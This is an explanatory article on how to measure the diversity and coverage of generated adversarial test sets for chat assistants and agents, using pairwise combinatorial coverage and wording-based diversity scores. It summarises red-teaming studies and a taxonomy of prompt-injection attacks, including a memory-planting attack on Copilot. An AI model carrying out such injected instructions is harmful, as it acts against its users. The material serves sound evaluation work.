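# Diversity and Coverage in Generated Adversarial Test Sets

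## What generated adversarial test sets are and how they can be uniform

An adversarial test set is a collection of inputs meant to make an AI model fail or break its rules. People or programs write or select the inputs. An input can be a single question, a long conversation, or a document containing an instruction that the model should ignore. Developers run these sets on their own models before release, and outside evaluators run them to compare models.

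Many of these inputs come from red teaming. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the practice as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes manual, automated and mixed methods. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a benchmark samples a declared distribution of inputs, while open-ended red teaming searches for failures and changes its inputs as it finds them. A search can show that a failure exists, but without a sampling model it can't be used to estimate how common the failure is. Generated test sets can come from either process, and problems arise when people treat the results of a search as a sample.

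### From an input to a success rate

A generator writes an input, the target model answers it, and a judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) decides whether the answer counts as a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this setup at DeepMind to test a chatbot for offensive replies. The generator was a large language model, the target was the same model set up as a chatbot, and the judge was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text. The generator wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt alone. The judge flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

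That 3.7% is an attack success rate: if the judge marks failures on *k* of *n* adversarial inputs, the rate is *k*/*n*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily this fraction moves while the target model stays the same. One cause is the number of attempts. An input that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of about 98%, so a tester who counts the best of 392 tries will report a far higher rate than one who tries once. Another cause is the judge. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, the expected attack success rate is then

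TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The measured rate also depends on which inputs are in the test set, so its diversity matters.

Evaluators turned to generated tests mainly because handwritten ones take so much labour. Perez and colleagues argued that the expense of human writers limits both the number and the diversity of tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, similarly says that human exercises take a long time and cannot supply the volume and variety of attacks that training needs. Anthropic adds that evaluations take long to build and may be outdated by the time they are ready, because the tests have leaked into the training data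 of newer models or the models have outgrown them. Its tool Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, writes scenarios to elicit it, simulates the user and any tools, and has a judge model score each conversation. Anthropic prepared evaluations of four behaviours this way in a few days.

Generating many test cases quickly does not guarantee variety. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that fail.

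### Diversity, coverage and representativeness

A test set's diversity, coverage and representativeness are easy to confuse. Diversity is how much the tests differ from one another. Coverage is what share of a stated list of features, combinations or scenarios the set tests. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the set match those in real use.

For example, an online shop's chat assistant might be allowed to explain the refund policy but not to promise a refund. The adversarial inputs are messages from customers who try to get a promise anyway. The shop's testers get eight scenarios by combining three features with two values each: language (English or Spanish), request type (a plain request, or a claim that an employee has already agreed) and conversation length (one message or ten).

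Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant gives in to 2% of plain single messages, 10% of single messages that claim prior approval, 20% of long plain conversations and 50% of long conversations with the claim, whatever the language. These four kinds make up 70%, 18%, 7% and 5% of real attempts, in that order. The last kind includes long Spanish conversations with the claim, which make up 1% of all real attempts. Four test sets of 40 inputs each would give the following results.

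| Test set | Diversity | Scenarios covered | Match with real use | Expected attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewordings of one short English message claiming prior approval | Low | 1 of 8 | Poor | 10% |
| Very different long Spanish conversations, all claiming prior approval | High | 1 of 8 | Very poor | 50% |
| Five tests for each scenario | Fairly high | 8 of 8 | Poor | 20.5% |
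| Random draws from the shop's logs | Middling | Probably not all 8 | Good | 7.1% |

The assistant is identical in every row. Its expected failure rate on any test set is the average of its failure rates in each scenario, weighted by each scenario's share of the tests. The testers choose these shares, knowingly or not. A scenario with no tests has no effect on the average, even if the assistant fails in it every time.

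The Spanish conversations could differ widely from one another: one customer might write in verse, another might quote consumer law, and a third might want to return a kayak. Any sensible measure of textual difference would rate the set highly, but it would still cover only one rare scenario. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critique of a coverage measure for neural networks. They argue that a very diverse test suite can have low coverage if it concentrates on corner cases, because most ordinary cases then go untested. They add that a suite can be good at exposing faults and still cover little.

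The critique by Kim and colleagues also gives a quick way to distinguish coverage from diversity. Adding a test should never lower coverage, because the new test cannot undo what the earlier ones covered, but it can lower measures of spread. Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything that the smaller one did. Their experiments concern neural networks' internal activity, not chat messages, but the argument also applies to chat messages, where the average difference between tests is a poor substitute for a checklist of what they cover.

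Coverage measured with a checklist is meaningful only relative to that list. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for building evaluation sets for document search, makes this explicit by assessing coverage only within a declared scope of users and their needs. A test set that scores eight out of eight fully covers the shop's list, but the list leaves out customers who send a photograph of a receipt.

For representativeness, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that a test set mirror the inputs a system will receive in production, and that testers also divide the set by input type, user intent, difficulty and language. Otherwise, common and easy requests may leave little room for the rare ones that often cause failures. The shop's random draws have this weakness, since a scenario that makes up 1% of real attempts has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing among 40 draws.

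### Two meanings of "uniform"

"Uniform" can describe two nearly opposite kinds of test set. A set can be narrow, meaning that nearly all its tests share the same feature values, or flat, meaning that every listed value gets the same number of tests. The shop's reworded English messages form a narrow set, and so do the Spanish conversations, judged by the listed features. Its five tests per scenario form a flat set.

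A narrow set leaves combinations untested, and adding more of the same cases does not help. Ten thousand rewordings of the same short English message cover one scenario, just as forty do. In the 2022 DeepMind experiments, Perez and colleagues also trained their generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour, its success rate rose from 3.7% to above 40%, but it kept producing one kind of successful question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A stronger penalty gave questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries, so this loss of variety was not inevitable.

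This kind of narrowing still occurs. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded a generator only for success and found that it kept about 62% of its initial diversity while its success rate rose. Published sets can also be narrow. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found that two well-known public benchmarks occupy a narrow region away from ordinary user queries, though they may still resemble real attacks.

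The resulting success rate can mislead in either direction. A rate of 40% may make a model look fragile everywhere when it has only one weakness. Once its developers fix that weakness, the same tests will return a rate near zero, and the model will look safe in situations nobody has tested.

Flat sets are usually deliberate, and the argument for them is decent. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, sorted ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests into 44 topics and found the coverage very uneven, with about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. They reasoned that requests on the neglected topics can be just as harmful, so they wrote ten instructions for each topic, 440 in all. This is a sensible design for finding out which topics a model handles badly.

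The overall average treats all topics as equally frequent, but real requests are far from evenly spread. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses 140 core prompts, ten for each of 14 hazard categories, and adds 60 from a collection of real conversations. Harmful requests in that collection are concentrated in three of the categories. In the shop example, equal weights raised the measured failure rate from 7.1% to 20.5%, because long conversations made up half the tests but only 12% of real attempts. Testers can correct for this by weighting results by real use, if they know how common each kind of request is.

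Equal counts can also hide differences in prompt quality. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. They judged only one of the ten prompts on political activities to be a clear violation of the policy; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. That category still makes up a sixteenth of the final score.

A flat set's own counts cannot reveal a feature that is missing from the list. Every instruction in the base version of SORRY-Bench is a command. Xie and colleagues did this on purpose, to separate the effect of topic from the effect of phrasing, and then rewrote the whole set in 20 other ways, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations. How often models complied changed notably with the phrasing. The 440 commands alone would have shown none of this, despite being perfectly balanced by topic. Even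 the 8,800 rewritten instructions apply only one change at a time, so the set doesn't include misspelled questions, which combine two.

Balance on single values does not guarantee balance on combinations either. Suppose the shop writes 20 short English tests and 20 long Spanish ones, and half of each group claim prior approval. Every listed value appears 20 times, but the set has no long English conversations or short Spanish ones, so four of the eight scenarios are empty. Pairwise coverage, which counts the pairs of values that appear together, would reveal the gap.

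### What Google asks testers to vary

Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, illustrates what practitioners try to vary. It recommends tests for every product policy and every known way of breaking it. The tests should cover common uses of the product, such as summarising documents, and rarer ones that could still occur. Their wording should vary in length, vocabulary and form, with direct and indirect requests and no duplicates. Their meaning should also vary, with a broad range of topics for each policy, including sensitive ones, across different uses and parts of the world.

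The guide also distinguishes explicitly adversarial inputs, which break a policy themselves or openly try to trick the model, from implicitly adversarial ones, which seem innocent but touch on contentious or sensitive subjects such as health, finance or religion. Safety filters tend to catch very toxic language, so the guide recommends creative phrasing and implicit inputs. A test set with only explicit inputs would be narrow in this respect, even if it covered many topics.

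Google suggests that people first write a small "seed" set, with dozens of examples per category, and then expand it with data synthesis tools. It also suggests analysing the finished set for variety of wording and meaning, coverage of policies and uses, and duplicates and noise. This analysis matters because a tool that expands a lopsided seed set may well reproduce its gaps on a larger scale.

The guide calls for test data that represents the vast range of ways people will use the product, but it also recommends that adversarial sets, unlike standard ones, favour inputs likely to cause trouble, including edge cases. As a compromise between these aims, it suggests making each seed example resemble real use as closely as possible while still aiming at a violation. This makes the individual tests realistic but not their proportions, so a success rate from such a set does not estimate how often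 the product fails its users.

The guide gives no figure for how much variety is enough, and the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. A product with ten policies, ten topics for each, five uses and five regions has 2,500 combinations before anyone varies the wording. A few dozen seed examples for each policy make a few hundred tests, so most combinations would have no seed example even if every test covered a different one.

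## Listing what tests should vary and counting what they cover

Software testers have faced this problem for decades. A program with thirty on-off settings has over a billion configurations, too many to test. Testers therefore choose tests so that every combination of values for each small group of settings, usually each pair, appears in at least one test. This method, called combinatorial testing, can quite easily be adapted to count what tests of chat assistants cover, but it is less clear whether it is also a good way to find their failures.

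Measuring coverage starts with a list of what the tests should vary. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines this list as a set of features, the values each feature can take, and constraints that exclude some combinations. A program's manual already contains most of this information, but for a chat assistant somebody has to write it.

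### From a product to a list of features

Suppose an energy supplier runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about bills and tariffs. The supplier's policies don't allow the assistant to waive a charge, discuss another person's bill, guarantee future prices, backdate a tariff or promise not to disconnect anyone. The adversarial inputs are messages from customers who try to get the assistant to do one of these things anyway. The policies therefore define one feature, request type, with five values. The other features come from the customers, what they use the assistant for, and the system around it.

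| Origin | Feature | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies | Request type | Waived charge; another person's bill; price guarantee; backdated tariff; promise not to disconnect |
| Users | Language | English; Welsh; Polish; Urdu |
| Users | Customer's situation | No bill yet; paid up; behind with payments |
| Uses | Conversation length | One turn; two to five turns; six or more turns |
| System | Channel | Web chat; phone |

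A turn is one message from the customer or, on the phone, one spoken remark, which speech recognition software transcribes for the assistant. A scenario combines one value from each row. For example, a Polish-speaking customer who is behind with payments might use eight turns of web chat to ask for a charge to be waived. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 possible scenarios.

Listing the features that tests should vary takes some fieldwork. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 features for testing two in-car assistants that recommend places to drivers, one of them BMW's. Some features describe content, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the price range, and these come from the database of places. The style features, such as politeness, slang and how indirectly people ask, come from reviewing real conversations and talking to BMW's experts. A last group imitates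 speech, with filler words, dropped words and words that sound like other words. A tester who worked only from a policy document would probably have left out the speech features, even though drivers talk to the car.

System context is easy to forget because much of it isn't in the text of the test. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document, email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. In one of their examples, a document contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address. The agent should treat that instruction as content if the user wanted a summary, but should send the report if the user asked it to follow the steps in the document. If a list of features described only the instruction, both cases would count as the same test.

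Because no single list suits every product, *CART*, a testing system from Microsoft (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), keeps risks, capabilities and attack strategies in separate lists that a team can change for each deployment. The energy supplier, for example, would have little need for tests that vary by cuisine.

### Choosing features and values

Customers differ in age, patience and whether their house number is odd or even, and a list of such features could grow without end. A feature belongs on the list if changing its value, and nothing else, could plausibly change whether the model fails. Language belongs because a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another, as Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) note in *ASTRAL*, a tool for safety testing. House number doesn't belong, and including it would make coverage look better than it is, because almost any test set contains both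 odd and even house numbers by accident.

When testers are unsure whether a property belongs on the list, they can look for evidence that it affects failure rates. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that five language models failed more often on longer problems, with about the same slope in each. That is a reason to list length, but it doesn't prove that length causes failures, since longer problems may be harder. Rewriting the same request gives a cleaner comparison. When Xie and colleagues did this for SORRY-Bench, the phrasing alone changed how often models complied.

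Chang and colleagues use a stricter version of the test for their own list. They include a feature only if no other feature expresses the same distinction and changing its value makes a real difference to which protections work, what they have to observe or where they have to step in. For example, they include whether an attack tries to alter an agent's long-term memory. A defence that limits what untrusted documents can make an agent do will stop many one-off attacks, but if a malicious rule gets into memory, the agent may treat it as trusted guidance in a later session.

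The values also need care, because the counting only works if each test has exactly one value for each feature. ASTRAL's list has 14 safety topics, 5 persuasion techniques and 6 writing styles, which makes 420 combinations. The styles include slang, misspellings and questions. A misspelled question in slang fits all three, but each combination includes only one style, so none of them specifies such a question. Sorokin and colleagues avoided this problem by making some styles separate features. Slang, for instance, has the values formal, neutral and slangy, and can appear with or without typing errors.

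The supplier has to watch for the same problem. "Behind with payments" and "moving house" would be bad values for the customer's situation, because many customers are both at once. If both matter, they should be separate features.

Length raises a different difficulty because it has to be divided into a finite set of values before testers can list it. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that this is true of any continuous quantity, and that each boundary is a guess about where behaviour changes. The supplier's list treats conversations of six and sixty turns as the same. If the assistant starts to lose track of earlier messages after thirty turns, for example, the list will not show it, and a boundary at thirty would be better than one at six.

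### Counting single values, pairs and larger groups

With the list in place, coverage is a fraction. Qin and colleagues define it for groups of any size *t*:

coverage at level *t* = (different valid combinations of *t* values that appear in the tests) / (all valid combinations of *t* values),

where the *t* values always come from *t* different features. At *t* = 1 this is single-feature coverage, which asks whether each value appears at all. At *t* = 2 it is pairwise coverage. Anything from *t* = 3 upwards is higher-order coverage, and when *t* equals the number of features, the fraction counts complete scenarios.

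The supplier's five features have 17 values in total. The number of value pairs for any two features is the product of their numbers of values. Language has 4 values and request type has 5, so they give 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, while language and situation give 4 × 3 = 12. Adding the results for all ten combinations of two features gives 113 pairs.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 adversarial messages for the supplier. All are in English, one turn long, sent by web chat, and from customers who are paid up. Only the request type varies, so the set covers 5 of the 360 combinations, one for each request type. It covers 26 of the 113 pairs of values, or 23%. Each of the five request types appears with one value of each of the four other features, which makes 20 pairs, and the four fixed values form another 6 among themselves.

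Pairwise coverage needs at least 20 tests, because language and request type form 20 pairs and each test can contain only one of them. In general, *t*-way coverage needs at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of values, here 5 × 4. Some sets need more than that, but 20 tests are enough in this case. Each cell in the following grid is one test and gives the customer's situation, the number of turns and the channel.

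| Request type | English | Welsh | Polish | Urdu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waived charge | No bill yet, 1, chat | Paid up, 2–5, phone | Behind, 6+, chat | No bill yet, 1, phone |
| Another person's bill | Paid up, 6+, phone | Behind, 1, chat | No bill yet, 2–5, phone | Paid up, 6+, chat |
| Price guarantee | Behind, 2–5, chat | No bill yet, 6+, phone | Paid up, 1, chat | Behind, 2–5, phone |
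| Backdated tariff | No bill yet, 1, phone | Paid up, 2–5, chat | Behind, 6+, phone | No bill yet, 1, chat |
| Promise not to disconnect | Paid up, 6+, chat | Behind, 1, phone | No bill yet, 2–5, chat | Paid up, 6+, phone |

Pick any two values from different features, such as Urdu and six or more turns, and at least one cell contains both. Each test includes ten pairs, so the work goes quickly. For larger groups the picture is less flattering:

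| Level | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible (lower bound) | Covered by the 1,000 similar tests | Covered by the grid of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single values | 17 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Pairs | 113 | 20 | 26 | 113 |
| Groups of three | 367 | 60 | 34 | 183 |
| Groups of four | 582 | 180 | 21 | 100 |
| Complete scenarios | 360 | 360 | 5 | 20 |

In this example, a test set that covers every pair covers half the groups of three and about a twentieth of the complete scenarios. A supplier that reported this as "100% coverage" without specifying pairs would mislead readers about how many scenarios it had tested.

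The grid also doesn't account for which combinations matter most. The customers most anxious about disconnection are presumably those who have fallen behind with payments, but only one test covers them, a one-turn phone call in Welsh.

Pairwise sets save more tests as the list of features grows, most clearly when each feature has two values. According to *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026), *N* tests can cover every pair of values for as many two-valued features as there are ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ means half of *N*, rounded up. Six tests can therefore cover every pair for ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings, and twelve tests can do so for 462 switches.

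By contrast, covering every complete scenario quickly becomes impractical. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with five values each, which have over 390,000 combinations and would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds per test. Their own in-car list has 11,664,000 combinations.

Qin and colleagues also describe a measure of repetition, which divides the number of different pairs in the tests by the number there would be if no pair were repeated. The grid scores 113 out of 200, or 56.5%. The 1,000 similar messages score 26 out of 10,000, or 0.26%. Unlike coverage, this score falls as the generator adds more similar messages.

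### Ruling out combinations that cannot occur

Impossible combinations have to be removed before counting. Sorokin and colleagues removed the food type whenever a driver asks for a car repair shop, because such a request makes no sense. Suppose the energy supplier sends all Polish and Urdu callers straight to human staff. The assistant then never takes a phone call in either language, so 2 of the 113 pairs and 90 of the 360 combinations are impossible. Changing "phone" to "chat" in the Polish and Urdu columns removes the impossible pairs from the grid, and its 20 tests still cover all 111 remaining pairs.

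Constraints can also combine to exclude a pair of values that no single rule mentions together. For example, if a form on the website intercepts every question about another person's bill, such questions can reach the assistant only by phone. Since no Polish caller reaches it by phone, no Polish customer can ask it about another person's bill. Serra and colleagues derive such implied exclusions before they look for tests. A tester who skips this step will keep looking for tests to cover combinations that cannot occur.

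Even a few forbidden pairs make it much harder to find the smallest test set. A formula gives the answer for two-valued features when no pairs are forbidden, but forbidden pairs make the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Testers therefore usually settle for a small set instead of the smallest. Standalone tools can build these sets, including NIST's ACTS, which covers groups of two to six values.

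For adversarial tests, the bigger danger is excluding too many combinations. A customer with no bill yet can still ask the assistant to waive a late-payment charge, and the assistant might agree even though no such charge exists. The tests should therefore keep the combination of "no bill yet" and "waived charge", since odd requests are part of what they are meant to cover. Sorokin and colleagues imposed no constraints in their safety tests because they saw no clear conflicts in meaning that they could remove without introducing bias.

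A wrong exclusion is hard to spot afterwards, since an excluded pair disappears from the total and the coverage percentage goes up. It also matters whether a combination is impossible or just unknown. Chang and colleagues rule out attacks on long-term memory if they know a system has no such memory. If they can't tell from the system's description, they record that they lack the information.

### Why software testers stop at small groups

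The case for covering small groups of features rests on failure data. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters (the software term for features) triggered most of the failures that its researchers studied from 1999 to 2004, and that larger groups triggered progressively fewer. A two-parameter fault might, for example, appear only when an aircraft's altitude is zero and some volume is below 2.2. A pairwise set that includes those values will trigger this fault, which tests that vary one parameter at a time can miss.

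NIST concludes that if no failure requires more than *t* values at once, covering every group of *t* values is in a sense as good as testing everything. In the fields it examined, all or nearly all failures involved six parameters or fewer.

The figures vary between studies. Qin and colleagues collect earlier results in which single values accounted for 29% to 82% of faults, pairs for 6% to 47%, groups of three for 2% to 19% and groups of four for 1% to 7%. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults. So pairwise testing catches most faults in most programs, but a tester doesn't know beforehand whether it will miss half the faults in a particular program. The same article describes a NIST review of 15 years of medical device recalls that found one error that occurred only when four values were combined.

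There is also some evidence that the method helps in practice. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe projects at six companies where two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose its tests by hand, as usual, and the other used a tool to generate pairwise tests. The pairwise teams were significantly more productive at running tests in every project. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source programs and found that coverage of value combinations is a valid predictor of how many faults a set detects. This is probably the most useful result for choosing between two test sets before running either.

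But the rule about small groups doesn't always hold. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, found that failures involved at most four to six values in its six studies, but called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports a counterexample in train control software, where faults involved more parameters than earlier studies had suggested and even covering every group of four might not give reasonable assurance. One suggested reason is that such software's behaviour depends on timing and on the exact values of continuous quantities, which a list of discrete values captures badly.

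### Why language models may be different

A language model is much more like the train software than a file compressor, and probably further from the usual cases than either. A conventional bug is repeatable, so if it appears when altitude is zero and volume is low, one test with those values will reveal it. A language model can answer the same message differently each time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes prompts that produced no failure in five attempts and then failed when the researchers sampled more answers. The grid has only one test for Polish customers who want a backdated tariff. If the energy assistant gives in to them 10% of the time, that test will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and five attempts would still miss it 59% of the time.

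A "combination" also means something different for a chat assistant. In software, a setting such as "Linux" is the actual input. "Polish, backdated tariff, behind with payments, six or more turns, web chat" describes an enormous number of possible conversations, and the test contains one of them. The model may fail on a slightly different wording, or because of something that no feature describes. Engineers know that small groups of values usually cause software failures because they can often trace a failure to a condition in the code and count the values in it, but they can seldom trace a chat assistant's bad reply this way.

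Features can interact in language models, sometimes strongly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment that tested all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. In OpenAI's GPT-4o models, combining all three kinds of instruction lowered the success rate by 3 to 12 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. Testing each kind of instruction separately would therefore have led to an overestimate of the success rate for the combination.

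The effect of one factor can even change direction depending on another. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), English answers to English prompts were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones. With Norwegian prompts, Norwegian answers were roughly 76 words longer, according to the fitted model. The study measured length, not failures, and its GPT-4o models are no longer new. Still, both results are reasons to test combinations, though they don't show that testing pairs of factors is enough.

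In the most direct comparison, careful arrangement showed little benefit over random draws. Sorokin and colleagues tested six language models for unsafe answers, and one of their methods was to cover groups of four feature values. It found about as many failures as random draws from the same features, and the failures were about equally varied. When the researchers sorted the failures into clusters, the share of clusters each method reached differed by at most two percentage points for every model.

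This is evidence against elaborate designs more than against lists, because the random method used the list too. Drawing evenly at random from a list covers pairs surprisingly well. For the energy supplier, 20 random draws would cover about 91 of the 113 pairs on average, and 100 draws would cover all of them about six times out of seven. An exact pairwise set is worth the trouble when each test takes a lot of work, such as a long phone conversation with a person. When a generator can easily write hundreds of tests, most of the benefit comes from having the list and drawing from all of it.

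Ugarte and colleagues report that ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe behaviours as an existing dataset with the same number of tests. But the comparison can't isolate the value of coverage, because ASTRAL's generator also had examples of earlier successes and, in one version, access to recent news.

Counting which pairs have been tested is more reliable than using pairs to predict failures, because the count is correct whether or not pairs explain most failures. Nobody has evidence about how the model behaves on an untested pair.

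### Nine benchmarks and the pairs they miss

Chang and colleagues did this kind of counting for prompt injection. They list nine features, which they call dimensions, with two values each. The right-hand column of the table shows the values that existing benchmarks generally represent less.

| Dimension | Usual value | Less common value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the source | Untrusted | Trusted |
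| Number of pieces | Whole attack in one input | Attack split across inputs |
| Visibility | User can see the instruction | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Applies at once | Applies only if something happens |
| Effect on the agent | No lasting change | Changes memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
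| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content |
| User's original task | Disrupted | Completed as well |

Nine two-valued dimensions make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. There are 36 ways to choose two dimensions and four value pairs for each choice, so 144 pairs in all. The researchers labelled the attacks in nine existing benchmarks and checked which pairs appeared in at least one of them. Together, the benchmarks represented the individual values broadly, but 19 of the 144 pairs (13%) were missing. Of the 36 pairs that combine two less common values, 15 (42%) were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108.

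These less common values also occur in six publicly documented attacks on real systems that Chang and colleagues labelled, which together include both values of every dimension. One attack on Microsoft's Copilot combined a condition, a lasting change and a completed task: once the user had replied to a follow-up question, the attack planted a rule in the assistant's memory, and the assistant still completed the summary the user had asked for.

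A benchmark's size did not predict its coverage. The largest, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but all of them target one email assistant in four scenarios. Contestants who try to beat the same system at the same task produce many wordings of a few kinds of attack, much like the supplier's 1,000 English messages. Coverage grows when a test adds a new task, a new way of delivering the instruction or a new kind of system. Trojan Hippo gave the researchers only five distinct inputs to label, but it covers conditional attacks on an agent's memory, which most of the benchmarks leave out. By the formula for on-off switches, six tests would be enough to cover all 144 pairs if one system could support every combination.

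The gaps collect among the less common values because most benchmarks use the usual values, and a specialised one tends to change only the one or two properties that its developers want to study. A test with *r* less common values contains *r*(*r* − 1)/2 of the 36 pairs. With one such value it contains none, with two it contains one, and with all nine it contains all 36. Adding another benchmark that changes only one property therefore can't close any of these 15 gaps.

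A single test with all nine unusual values would be a poor way to close those gaps, though. If the attack failed, nobody could tell whether the model had resisted it or had failed to decode it, in which case the other eight values had no chance to affect the result. Pairwise coverage counts a pair of values as covered whenever both appear in a test, even if one or both had no such chance.

Some gaps are easier to fill than others. Anyone can encode an existing attack, so Chang and colleagues treat encoding separately when they count pairs. Attacks that depend on conditions, memory or several inputs usually require changes to the benchmark or the simulated system. The researchers generated some combinations to supplement an existing benchmark, and these exposed failures that the original cases had not.

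### How much depends on the nine dimensions

The 13% figure depends on this list and this way of labelling. For LLMail-Inject, Chang and colleagues labelled the four scenarios, not each of the 208,095 attacks. If some contestants encoded their instructions or made them conditional, the scenario labels could miss it, and the benchmark would cover more than the audit suggests. The complete data for another benchmark, AgentPI, isn't public, so its labels are based on the description in the paper. Two benchmarks don't specify whether the agent should trust the source of the instruction, and two others don't describe the agent's actions precisely enough to label the intended effect. Better information might fill some of the 19 gaps.

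Some labels depend on conventions. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics. A travel company might reasonably treat them as the same topic, which would change the label of some attacks from "unrelated" to "related". Readability depends on the reader, because a reviewer who knows only English needs a translation of an instruction in Polish, but one who knows Polish does not.

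The choice of dimensions matters even more. Chang and colleagues chose their nine dimensions for what they mean to a defender, and they don't claim that the set is complete. They mention the medium of the attack (text, image or audio) as a possible addition for agents that handle more than text. Suppose someone adds it with two values, text and image, and finds that all nine benchmarks use only text. There are then 180 pairs, and the 18 that combine an image with an existing value are all untested. The untested share rises from 13% to 21% (37 of 180), even though the benchmarks are the same.

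Removing a dimension can have the opposite effect. Two coverage percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same list, exclusions and labelling rules. The individual gaps depend less on these choices than the percentage does. Dropping the topic dimension would change the percentage, but the remaining missing pairs would still have no tests. A developer whose agent has a long-term memory and reads hidden text can check that pair directly.

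## Measuring how much the tests differ

Feature counts treat all tests with the same feature values alike. If the energy supplier writes fifty tests in which a Polish customer asks for a backdated tariff, the count can't show whether they are fifty different conversations or one conversation with the name changed. It also misses any difference that isn't on the feature list. To check for either problem, testers need to measure diversity in the texts themselves.

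Dozens of such measures exist, and they can disagree about which of two sets is more diverse, partly because "diversity" covers several properties. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) use a division that unifies older definitions from ecology and economics. Variety is the number of kinds in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. If 996 of the supplier's 1,000 messages ask for a waived charge and the other four each cover a different request type, the set has almost no balance, even though it includes every request type on the list and so has as much variety as the list allows.

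### Shared words

The simplest measures compare wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct-n score is the share of a set's n-grams that are different:

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the set) / (all n-grams in the set).

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a group of reference texts. Testers score each test against all the others and take the average, so a high self-BLEU means a repetitive set:

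self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σᵢ BLEU(test i, all other tests), with BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here *N* is the number of tests, pₙ is roughly the share of a test's n-grams that also occur in the other tests, and *b* is a penalty for very short texts.

Both scores are cheap and good at catching near-copies. Paraphrase defeats them, though. Take three messages to the supplier's assistant:

- "Please waive the late charge on my bill"
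- "Could you cancel that penalty fee for me"
- "Please show the late charge on Anna's bill"

The request to waive the charge and the request to cancel the fee are the same test, but they have no words in common, so together they get a distinct-2 score of 14/14. The messages about my bill and Anna's bill test two different policies, but they share three word pairs, so they score only 11/14. A tester who chose between the pairs by this score would keep the one that tests the same policy twice.

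The amount of text also affects the scores. Suppose 100 messages of ten words each use 400 different words, for a distinct-1 score of 0.4. Another 900 messages, just as varied, might bring the vocabulary to 1,500 words, but the score would fall to 0.15 because common words keep recurring. Self-BLEU has a similar problem, since every extra test is another place where a phrase can turn up. Neither score is much use for comparing sets of different sizes, or short questions with long conversations.

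Translation pushes the scores the other way. If the supplier writes 250 messages in English and translates them into Welsh, Polish and Urdu, the resulting 1,000 messages will share few phrases across languages. They will look far more diverse than 1,000 English messages, although they contain only 250 distinct requests. The translations may still be worth having, but the feature list already records the difference in language more clearly than these scores do.

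### Distances and clusters

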